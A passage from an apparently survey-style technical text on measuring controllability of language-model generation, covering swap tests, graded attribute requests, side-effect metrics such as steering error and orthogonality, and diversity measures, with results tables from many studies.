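Chai and colleagues compared both repairs with the ordinary model, PPLM and GeDi, generating under every code. They also tested a variant of GeDi whose models all read the context. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with a text that a person wrote for the same context:

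| Method | Headlines: accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Meta-reviews: accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Advertisements: accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | 78.0% | 32.6 | 76.5% | 21.4 | 68.1% | 27.8 |
| PPLM | 76.3% | 29.5 | 74.7% | 21.9 | 69.3% | 27.0 |
| GeDi | 78.5% | 31.7 | 74.9% | 17.3 | 83.3% | 23.2 |
| GeDi with context | 82.7% | 32.5 | 83.7% | 19.9 | 77.9% | 27.7 |
| Resampling | 79.0% | 32.3 | 71.2% | 21.1 | 70.1% | 27.4 |
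| FAST | 82.5% | 32.5 | 87.1% | 21.9 | 80.5% | 28.1 |

Every article got both codes in the headline task, so sensitivity can be calculated directly from accuracy. FAST raised sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.65, a real improvement, but the article still had a good deal of influence.

GeDi had the highest accuracy on advertisements, although its lead over FAST was within the variation between training runs. But its ROUGE-1 score was close to the 22.9 of a model with no code, so many of its advertisements probably made the right kind of pitch but left out some of the expected content. Chai and colleagues suggest that GeDi loses quality because it combines the code with the context only during decoding, whereas the other methods feed both into the same model.

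Resampling lowered ROUGE-1 on all three tasks. Accuracy on meta-reviews also fell by about five points, though the result varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. This happened even though resampling had largely removed the correlation. On the headline training set, a classifier's accuracy at guessing the length from the article fell from 80% to 52% after resampling, and to 59% with FAST.

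Repetition seems to be part of the problem, because drawing with replacement copies the rare examples many times. When Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 headlines without replacement, still favouring rare combinations, accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 71.9% for a random 10,000, and ROUGE-1 was about the same. Wrong labels may also contribute, because an example that looks like a rare combination may just be mislabelled, and resampling gives it extra weight.

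PPLM should be compared with other methods under the same decoding settings. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, PPLM reached 74.7% control of meta-reviews, almost five points above the 70% for codes alone. The other methods were reported with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts as it generates. Codes alone reached 76.5% that way, which makes PPLM look slightly worse if the difference in decoding is ignored.

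FAST's gain on advertisements is probably smaller than the table suggests. The same classifier filtered its training data and scored the final outputs, so FAST could have learned that classifier's mistakes. When a weaker classifier did the filtering, accuracy was 76.6%. When professional judges categorized the advertisements, accuracy was 52.1% for codes alone and 58.4% for FAST, a gain of about six points, compared with twelve when the classifier did the scoring. The headline results don't have this weakness because they were scored by counting characters.

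The swap test can also be too strict. For an article about an earthquake app, the ordinary model wrote an 86-character headline under "long" and a 62-character one under "short". The code had an effect, but the second headline counts as a failure because it exceeds 55 characters. FAST's headline under "short" had 49 characters.

A model shouldn't follow every opposing request. One meta-review code calls for a sentence about the authors' rebuttal, but some contexts contain no information about one. A model can follow the code in those cases only by inventing a rebuttal, which FAST would then add to its training data. Chai and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it is a reason to remove such contexts before training as well as testing.

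### Replacing a keyword with its antonym

When the control signal can be any words, there is no fixed list of codes to swap, so *MEGATRON-CNTRL* (Xu, Patwary and colleagues, 2020) tests control by replacing a keyword with an antonym. The system writes five-sentence stories one sentence at a time. It predicts keywords for the next sentence, looks up related facts in a knowledge base, and writes the sentence with those facts in its input. For the test, the smallest model wrote a story, and a program found the first keyword with an antonym in the dictionary WordNet. A model then rewrote the story from that point, using the antonym in place of the keyword.

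For each of the 200 cases, five annotators saw the opening, both sets of keywords and both stories, and judged whether the new story had changed in line with the antonym. The majority said yes for 77.5% of stories with the 124-million-parameter model, 84.5% with the 355-million model, and 91.5% with the 8.3-billion model.

The test keeps the story's opening fixed and replaces the original keyword with its antonym. Because the system predicted the original keyword from that opening, the antonym usually opposes what the context suggests, which makes this a harder test than a random split. With 200 stories, the gap between the smallest and largest models is too big to be due to chance.

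However, these percentages do not measure sensitivity to the keyword. The system samples its words, so a second run with the same keyword would also have produced a different story, and Xu and colleagues do not report that comparison. The annotators also knew which change to look for, which makes it easier to accept a loose connection. When the larger models were tested, the original story still came from the smallest model, so the change of model caused some of the difference between the two stories.

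A "yes" also doesn't mean that the story is about the new keyword, because Xu and colleagues noticed that some stories mention a keyword once and then move to another subject. The antonyms can be strange too. In a story about a road trip, "driving" became "attract", and the largest model wrote about visiting attractions, including a water park. The story followed the new word, but it isn't the opposite of a story about driving.

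A blind version would be more informative. Annotators would get the two stories and the two keywords in random order and match each story to its keyword. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 77.5% could be compared with a chance rate of 50%.

### How much the output changes anyway

The missing comparison in the antonym test matters because almost any edit can change a language model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 14.9% of them differently. Paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1% of the answers. The result of the gender swap alone would therefore overstate the evidence of bias, since nearly all of the effect would have occurred with any edit of that kind.

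Comparing a real edit with a paraphrase is fair only if both change about the same amount of text. When Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase descriptions of patients, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%. They therefore match each paraphrase to the number of tokens that the real edit changes. Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt are not a sufficient baseline. In a reanalysis of an earlier study, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase.

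This problem affects sensitivity less than a count of changed outputs, because opposite changes cancel out in sensitivity. If rewording the signal turns 7% of texts from positive to negative and another 7% from negative to positive, 14% have changed but the share of positive texts is the same. Rewording can still shift the output in one direction by accident, so the procedure includes a reworded signal.

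Yes-or-no scores can also miss a real effect. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing it to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5. This shift rarely reversed an answer because the model usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. Token probabilities are worth recording alongside yes-or-no scores when they are available and the output is a short answer.

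### Adding a run with no signal

Sensitivity compares two signals, so it can't show whether both work. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of models on each choice with no cue, a cue towards option A and a cue towards option B. The cues were mostly single sentences, such as a statement of the user's preference. Across three sets of questions, a cue shifted the share of choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the run without a cue shifted it by 1 to 2.5.

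In one example, DeepSeek had to save either five young people or six old ones, and without a cue it chose the larger, older group. It saved the young in 5 of 8 trials with a cue favoring the young, and in 6 of 8 with a cue favoring the old. Both cues shifted the choice substantially toward the young, but the sensitivity is 5/8 − 6/8, or −0.125, which is close to the value for a signal with no effect.

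Such backfires made up 17.7% of the significant effects on the life-saving questions and 10.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias. When a model already had a preference on the life-saving questions, cues against it backfired 26.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for cues in its favour. The reasoning that models wrote before a backfire often mentioned fairness or discrimination, so even resistance to bias can distort a swap test.

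Because these cues were hints rather than instructions, ignoring them isn't necessarily a failure of control. But the same asymmetry can affect ordinary requests. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), a benchmark of persona traits, found that models often start far from neutral on a trait and tend to be easier to push towards less of it than towards more.

Conflicting instructions pose a similar problem, because a model may prefer one of them. *Control Illusion* (2025) measures this preference by checking which of two incompatible constraints a model follows regardless of which has priority. It also reports how often the model follows the priority constraint, counting only outputs that satisfy exactly one of the two. A model that satisfied neither constraint in 80% of its outputs and only the priority constraint in the other 20% would get a perfect score on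 that measure. The share of outputs that satisfy neither should therefore be reported separately.

### Swapping system prompts

The largest recent swap test of system prompts is by Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 instruction-tuned models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail and in several wordings, and collected about 2.4 million responses. A judge model classified each response without seeing the system prompt. Six of the prompts had a matching type of response:

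| Response the prompt asks for | Share under that prompt | Share under the other prompts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 47.4% | 32.3% | 15.1 |
| Following higher-priority instructions | 9.1% | 1.3% | 7.8 |
| Direct answer | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| Refusal | 20.8% | 15.5% | 5.3 |
| Safe alternative | 6.8% | 2.8% | 4.0 |
| Treating quoted text as data | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.7 |

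All six prompts had small effects in the right direction. A success rate alone would have been misleading, because direct answers were the most common of the requested responses, but most of them would also have appeared under another prompt.

The differences partly understate control, because these prompts set conditions. A prompt to ask for clarification when the intent is unclear doesn't call for a question every time. For refusals, Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore looked separately at harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and safe ones, which it shouldn't. With H as the share of harmful requests refused and F as the share of safe ones refused, they computed

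d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means that it refuses more of everything.

Prompts to refuse harmful requests gave an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts to answer directly, and c was lower in all 13 models. d′ hardly differed between prompts. At a typical d′ of 2.4, this change in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The models became more cautious in general, which was only part of the instruction. More detailed prompts lowered c further, again without reliably improving d′.

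The study's main weakness is its judge, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that agreed with a human rater on only 68.6% of 105 responses, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The study included three leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but tested refusals on only 28 to 30 requests per model, so its results are weak evidence about any one of them.

### Swapping personas

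In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) built personas that combine a demographic label with an opinion. The two can conflict, as in a political liberal who supports higher military spending. The opinion is the control signal and the label is the context. The researchers used surveys to identify which opinions were common in each group, and GPT-4 to judge whether the generated statements supported the requested opinion.

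For political personas, the average success rate across seven models was 92.5% when the opinion fitted the label's stereotype, 75.9% when it didn't, and 91.6% with no label. Compared with no label, a matching stereotype therefore made almost no difference, but a conflicting one lowered the success rate by 15.7 percentage points. The gap between matching and conflicting opinions was smaller for race (89.1% against 81.2%) and gender (82.8% against 78.1%).

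Those models are old now, but small models still have the problem. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 8 billion parameters descriptions of survey respondents and asked them to answer as those respondents would. On politics, the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models each got 13.8% of answers right. Because their scores were identical, they were probably giving the same stock answers to everyone. After training with the paper's method, they scored 48.4%, 30.8% and 47.2%, respectively. Giving each model another respondent's description and seeing whether its answers change would directly test whether it uses the description.

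Studies of personalised models have made this kind of swap. *PRIME* (2025) replaced each user's history, and the model weights trained on it, with those of another user, varying how similar the two users were. Performance fell in every case. However, another user's history may also cover different subjects, which alone could lower performance. *Less Is Personal* (2026) therefore includes a stricter swap, which replaces a record with one from another user that has similar content and is about equally relevant to the question. Its conclusions still depend on how well the records were matched.

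Changing one fact at a time avoids much of this difficulty. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied 57 attributes, such as risk tolerance, while keeping the question fixed, and measured how far each change moved the log-odds between two answers. Averages hid differences between attributes. In OLMo-3, the first stage of instruction training strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender for all three question types.

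The measured effects also depended on the wording of the prompt. In all six instruction-trained models that Zhou and colleagues tested this way, a pattern fitted to one wording predicted the effects under another less well than a pattern fitted to the new wording. The predictions often worsened less when only the worked examples in the prompt changed. A swap test of a persona should therefore use several wordings, and its results should include the spread between them as well as the average.

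## Asking for more or less of an attribute

A graded control signal sets the amount of an attribute, for example to make a letter slightly more formal or a story three-quarters about sport. The swap test still applies, with more than two settings to compare, but a single success rate isn't enough to show every kind of failure. The attribute has to increase when the requested amount does, it has to increase by the right amount, and the rest of the text should stay the same. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

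### Whether asking for more produces more

Lin and Riedl (2021), in *Plug-and-Blend*, tested whether a text's topic follows a graded request. They extended the weighted-decoding method GeDi so that two control codes act on each token at once:

p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c₁, c₂) ∝ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · p(c₁ | y₁ … yₜ)^w₁ · p(c₂ | y₁ … yₜ)^w₂

The strengths w₁ and w₂ add up to a fixed total, so a request for 75% sports and 25% business divides that total three to one. GPT-2 continued the same opening under five different splits, and a separate classifier judged how likely each new sentence was to be about sports rather than business. In one example, the opening was about people protesting against a court ruling:

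| Sports share requested | What the new sentence was about | Classifier's probability of sports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | a bank in default | 24% |
| 25% | a fine for a company that owns a team | 37% |
| 50% | players | 84% |
| 75% | a coach in the crowd | 65% |
| 100% | a coach in hospital | 86% |

Lin and Riedl scored the order with Kendall's rank correlation, in the version called τ-a. It takes every pair of outputs and checks whether the one with the higher request also has the higher score:

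τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Five outputs make ten pairs. Here only the 50% and 75% outputs are in the wrong order, so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and random orders average 0. Five outputs in random order reach 0.8 or more about 4% of the time, so one sequence is weak evidence. Lin and Riedl averaged over 100 sequences for each combination of topics and total strength, and the averages were significantly better than for sentences in shuffled order. A higher total strength improved the order but also raised perplexity, more steeply beyond twice GeDi's usual strength.

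Kendall's τ ignores the size of the differences. In the example, the even blend scores almost as high for sports as the pure sports request, but this puts only one pair in the wrong order. Scores of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54% would get a perfect 1, although the output would hardly have changed. The classifier also measures amount poorly. Its 84% is its confidence that the sentence is about sports, and a single mention of players may be enough to produce it.

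Even the order can break down when a request covers two attributes. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, prompted three models for stories, arguments and descriptions at five levels of an attribute, from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 compared the outputs two at a time, and Labroo and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation, another measure of order that runs from −1 to 1. These are the results for humour in stories:

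| Model | Humour only | Persuasiveness also requested, at a constant level | Persuasiveness also requested, at random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In the middle column, the request for persuasiveness is the same at all five humour levels, so changes in that request can't explain the drop. A second requirement in the prompt was enough to weaken Llama's response to the first. Testing each attribute separately would have missed this.

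Some attributes barely changed even when they were requested alone. When Llama wrote arguments, the correlation between requested and judged clarity was −0.02. Perhaps these models write as clearly as they can by default, and a request for an unclear argument is too unusual to have much effect.

### Whether the change has the right size

If the request and the evaluator use the same numerical scale, the slope of a line fitted to judged level against requested level shows how strongly the output responds. A slope of 1 means the judged level rises one point for every point requested. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, gave Qwen3-8B instructions such as "formality: 2/7" and had GPT-5-mini rate the outputs from 1 to 7. The average slope was 0.32, so raising the request from 2 to 6 raised the judged level by about 1.3 points instead of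 4.

Zhang and colleagues also built a slider that acts during generation. The program runs the generator with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone" and scales the difference:

new score of a token = log p(token | without phrase) + λ · [log p(token | with phrase) − log p(token | without phrase)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, at λ = 1 the result is the ordinary prompt, and higher values exaggerate the phrase's effect. Amplifying the difference between two control codes works on the same principle. Scaling the phrase's effect this way raised the slope to 0.61, and the effect levelled off at a λ of about 3.3. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters (kappa = 0.41). A judge that avoids the ends of the scale would flatten both slopes, so the comparison between the two methods is more trustworthy than either slope.

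The slope can be 1 even if every output is off by the same amount, such as two levels too formal. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng and colleagues therefore report separately whether the outputs are in the right order, how well they fit a straight line, and how large the average error is. They asked models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1 and used a trained classifier to score how formal the stories were. Without worked examples in the prompt, even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 1/3 for stories of random formality.

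Giving every story a formality of 0.5 is a harder baseline to beat than giving each one a random formality. If requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this baseline also misses by 0.25 on average. The error alone therefore can't show that the 14-billion-parameter model responded to the request. The correlation between requested and measured formality shows that it did, so both figures are needed.

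After each attempt, Cheng and colleagues told the model what level of formality they had requested and what level it had produced. This feedback did not reliably correct the error, and the next story often overshot in the other direction. Worked examples helped more for two of the three small models in this test. With five examples and five rounds of dialogue, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09.

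A developer can also adjust the signal based on how the output responds. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persona Dosing* for a steering method whose strength setting isn't expressed in units of behaviour. They measured the average trait score, from 0 to 100, at several strengths on ten questions. They then fitted a non-decreasing curve of score against strength and used it to find the strength for each requested score. On ten new questions, when the requested sycophancy scores were 20, 40, 60 and 80, Qwen3-8B's average scores were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

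Across seven traits and three models, the measured level differed from the requested level by an average of 4.7 to 6.2 points. These averages include only requests for levels the controller could reach, which were 14 to 22 of the 28 requests per model. Gemma-3-4B had the smallest error but also the fewest reachable requests. The curve relating strength to trait level doesn't carry over when the controller changes. After further training of the Qwen controller, the strength needed for a sycophancy level of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

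These requests specify an average score. An average of 60 can come from replies that are all moderately sycophantic, or from a mixture in which 60% are extremely sycophantic and the rest are not sycophantic at all. A user who sees one reply at a time would notice the difference, so the spread of scores matters too.

### Asking for a minimum level

Some graded requests set a minimum. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, asked Mistral-7B for biographies and told it how confident it should be in the information it gave, for example 90%. An automatic method called FactScore split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. A biography met the level c if

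correct facts / all facts ≥ c

To train the model for this task, Gong and colleagues started from biographies it had written without any such instruction. GPT-4 split them into facts, and Mistral's own probabilities gave a confidence for each fact. A program then deleted the least certain facts until the rest met the level, and GPT-4 joined them into a text again. Repeating this for levels from 0.1 to 1.0 produced 3,302 training examples. The table gives the share of 183 test biographies that met each level:

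| Method | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

At 0.9, the percentages correspond to 23 biographies with training, 10 without control and 7 with the instruction alone. Training helped, but 87% of the trained model's biographies still fell short. At 0.8, the counts are 34, 29 and 27, and differences that small could be due to chance.

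The last row can show a higher percentage for level 1.0 than for level 0.9, even though a biography with no errors meets both levels, because the trained model wrote a new set of biographies for each requested level. At least 23.6% of the biographies it wrote for level 1.0 met the 0.9 level, compared with 12.6% of those it wrote for level 0.9, so a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%.

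Length is the likely explanation. In a biography with fewer than ten facts, one error takes accuracy below 90%, so levels 0.9 and 1.0 both require zero errors. Short texts also meet that requirement more often. If each fact has an independent 80% chance of being correct, a text with 20 facts is free of errors about 1% of the time, and a text with five facts about 33% of the time. The training examples for level 1.0 had lost the most facts, so the model probably learned to write less when asked for 100%.

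Meeting a minimum is also weak evidence of control, because a model that always writes very cautiously would meet every requested level. Gong and colleagues therefore plotted average factuality against the requested level, and found that it rose for the trained model but showed no consistent trend for the other two methods. This result is still open to doubt because FactScore both determined how many facts to delete from the training examples and scored the final biographies, so the trained model may have learned some of FactScore's mistakes.

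### Measuring everything that moves

The tests above score the requested attributes and leave other changes unmeasured. Chang and colleagues measured several attributes at once by treating each text as a point in a space with four dimensions:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which rises with words per sentence and syllables per word.
- Formality compares the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
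- Lexical diversity is roughly the number of words a text runs for before it becomes too repetitive.
- Length is the number of words.

Fixed rules score all four dimensions, so the same text always gets the same scores. Chang and colleagues rescaled each dimension so that 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of 8,303 texts from news, Reddit, novels and television recaps. For length, 0 means 78 words and 1 means 1,509.

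Chang and colleagues then wrote 32 requests for each of 64 texts, or 2,048 in all. Each request specified changes to three attributes and none to the fourth. The changes ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, but the prompt described them in words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. Because "slightly" doesn't specify an exact number, the researchers sorted the requested and actual positions into the same coarse steps before comparing them.

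Let z₀ be the position of the original text, z\* the requested position and ẑ the position of the rewrite. The requested movement is r = z\* − z₀, the actual movement is m = ẑ − z₀, and the remaining gap is e = z\* − ẑ. The three measures are

steering error = ‖e‖

miscalibration = |e · r| / ‖r‖²

orthogonality = ‖e − (e · r / ‖r‖²) r‖ / ‖m‖

*Steering error* is the straight-line distance between the rewrite and the target. *Miscalibration* is the part of this gap that lies along the requested direction, as a share of the requested movement. *Orthogonality* measures side effects, and is the part of the gap at right angles to the requested direction, as a share of the actual movement.

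Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.5, and a user asks for a difficulty of 0.6 with no change in formality. The rewrite has a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.8.

- The requested movement is (0.4, 0), the actual movement is (0.3, 0.3) and the gap is (0.1, −0.3).
- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
- The rewrite is 0.1 short of the requested difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
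- Formality moved by 0.3 and the total movement was √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

An evaluator that checked only difficulty would find that the rewrite made three-quarters of the requested change, but would miss that formality changed just as much as difficulty.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual movement. In this example, the angle is 45°. Orthogonality depends only on direction, so a rewrite at (0.21, 0.52) would have an orthogonality of 0.89 even though the text had hardly changed. A rewrite that became easier to read and stayed equally formal would score a perfect 0, despite moving in the opposite direction. Its miscalibration would be above 1, which is one reason to report the measures together.

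### How far models missed

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 had a slightly lower one of 0.429. Choosing random levels for each attribute would give an error of 0.770. Returning every text unchanged would give about 0.67, according to a rough calculation based on how Chang and colleagues drew their requests, ignoring the coarse steps. Llama's error was therefore about a third lower than if it had left the texts unchanged.

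Larger models came closer to making the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B. Side effects were harder to reduce. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of the models tested, at 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46° from the requested direction for a text that moved broadly that way.

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. The first was better prompting. Adding specific editing advice and dropping an instruction to leave everything else alone reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Some prompts also reduced side effects slightly, but orthogonality stayed high under all of them, including those that instructed the model to change nothing else.

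Best-of-N sampling generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four samples, the small model's median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with one attempt. This doesn't make the small model more controllable than GPT-4.1, because keeping the best of four can only lower the error. It does show that the small model could produce better rewrites, but these were rare, and each doubling of the number of samples reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

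For reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues simplified the task to reading difficulty and formality, with only one of them to change. The reward was higher when the steering error was lower. They also trained versions that were rewarded for only one part of the error, and tested all of them on 1,024 new requests. The table gives averages, which are not comparable with the medians for four attributes:

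| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error reduced it by 60%, and a single rewrite was then better than the best of 128 from the untrained model. Nearly all of the gain came from lower miscalibration, since orthogonality rose slightly. The untrained model's orthogonality was low partly because it returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. After training, it no longer did this.

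The last two rows show why the reward needs both parts. The model trained only to avoid side effects caused almost none, but it was worse than the untrained model at making the requested change.

One of the trained model's rewrites also shows a weakness in the scales. Asked to make a news text less formal, the model added phrases such as "totally getting roasted". The filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words and raised the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. The chatty version is therefore much harder to read by the formula, though many readers would probably disagree.

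### Whether side effects are avoidable

In ordinary writing, harder texts tend to be more formal. One could object that a model asked for harder text must also make it more formal, so orthogonality penalises it for writing naturally.

Chang and colleagues reply that the two scales measure different things. Sentence length and syllables determine reading difficulty, while parts of speech determine formality, so a writer can change one without the other. In one example, they asked for a social media post to be made more formal and easier to read. The untrained model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question", which was more formal but harder to read. The trained model also used more formal words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5 and met both parts of the request.

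The models performed worse on such combinations. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions, its median steering error was 0.535, compared with 0.404 when both had to move the same way. Reinforcement learning nearly removed the corresponding gap in side effects for the small model, from 0.114 to 0.005, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign of more independent control. But most of that change came from same-direction requests getting worse. Their average orthogonality, the measure of side effects, rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the average for opposing requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

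Chang and colleagues also checked whether the links between attributes came from the original texts. They fitted a statistical model to the small Llama's rewrites, controlling for each original text and its instructions, and examined the remaining correlations between attributes. Many had the opposite sign from those in the original texts. This suggests that the language model adds links of its own, although Chang and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

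The reply is convincing for difficulty and formality, where the example proves that the combination is possible. It is less clear how low the error could go when three attributes must change and a fourth stay fixed. Chang and colleagues assume that every target is reachable. Scoring rewrites by skilled editors with the same formulas would show how much of the remaining error a better model could avoid.

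### Results on newer models

This probe covered models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and from Llama 3 to 3.3, as well as Qwen3, o1-mini, o3-mini and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have replaced most of them. Two studies from 2026 made related requests of more recent models, mostly small, fast versions.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked models for passages at five levels of reading difficulty. Each level was a range of grades, such as 8 to 10, measured by averaging four readability formulas. With a single prompt, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote 31.6% of passages in the requested range, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote 21.1%. The requests covered the five levels about equally, so a model that wrote every passage at the same level would score about 20%. With only 38 passages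 per model, these success rates are little evidence that the models responded to the requested level.

Zhou and colleagues then added a feedback loop. A program measures the passage and prompts the model to replace words or restructure sentences. It keeps an edit only if the edit brings the score closer to the target and preserves enough of the names, numbers and keywords. With at most five rounds, this hit the target range in 92.5% to 98.8% of cases. The two sets of results can't be compared exactly, because the loop started from existing passages and one of its three models was different, but the gap between them is far too large for these differences to explain.

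The loop optimises the same formulas used to measure success, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so the result shows control over a readability score, not over how difficult people find the text. The content check is also incomplete, because it detects when a name or number disappears but not when the edited sentence keeps it and makes a different claim about it.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies a side effect of this kind that none of Chang and colleagues' four dimensions would measure. Belem, Wu and colleagues asked models to paraphrase or restyle sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then checked whether the new versions sounded more or less certain than the originals. In one case, a report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

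Averaged over four tasks, certainty changed in 30.0% of rewrites by GPT-5.4-nano, 43.0% by Claude Haiku 4.5, 46.7% by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 49.4% by Llama-3.3-70B. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The requested style made a large difference for Claude and Gemini. Claude changed the certainty of scientific findings in 48.1% of cases when paraphrasing them and 74.8% when rewriting them as newspaper reports. Both models tended to adopt the phrasing of science journalism, with stronger verbs such as "discovered". Prompts aimed at preserving certainty made these changes less frequent but did not eliminate them.

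GPT-5.4-mini made these comparisons. Certainty is hard to judge even for people, who agreed with one another only weakly. The model's verdicts correlated more strongly with the average human opinion than a typical person's did (rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.34), so the overall pattern is more reliable than the verdict on any one sentence.

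## What diversity measures add

A system can score well on control accuracy by repeating a few safe texts. For example, ten copies of "What a wonderful day!" satisfy ten requests for positive text. Researchers therefore often report a diversity measure alongside control accuracy to detect repetition. Most diversity measures don't take the control signal into account, so a system that ignores every request can still score well on them.

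### Three common measures

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of n-grams. For example, the output "the film was great fun" has four word pairs, and "the film was dull" has three. "The film" and "film was" occur in both, so the seven pairs include five different ones, and distinct-2 is 5/7, or about 0.71.

*Self-BLEU* compares the outputs with one another using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams (usually runs of one to four words) also occur in a set of reference texts. It scores each output using all the others as references and averages the scores, so a lower value means more diversity. If we count only word pairs, the first output shares two of its four pairs with the second, and the second shares two of its three with the first, for an average of 0.58.

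*N-gram entropy* also takes into account how often each n-gram occurs:

H = − Σ p(g) · log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the share of all n-grams that are g. Two pairs in the example have a share of 2/7 and three have a share of 1/7, which gives 2.24 bits. Seven different pairs would give 2.81.

Distinct-n depends heavily on length, because common words keep coming back as a text goes on. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew texts of different lengths from one fixed distribution of words, and the score dropped sharply as length increased. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a sample of 100,000 tokens can't have a distinct-1 above 0.3, while a sample of 1,000 can reach 1. Their *expectation-adjusted distinct* score, EAD, divides instead by the number of different tokens that random draws from the vocabulary would produce:

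EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

Here N is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens and V is the vocabulary size. Two of the ten dialogue systems in the comparison had the same distinct score, 2.35, but one wrote replies averaging 9.93 words and the other 8.67. The system with longer replies had the higher EAD (5.23 against 4.80), and people also rated its replies as more diverse. Across all ten systems, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for the distinct score.

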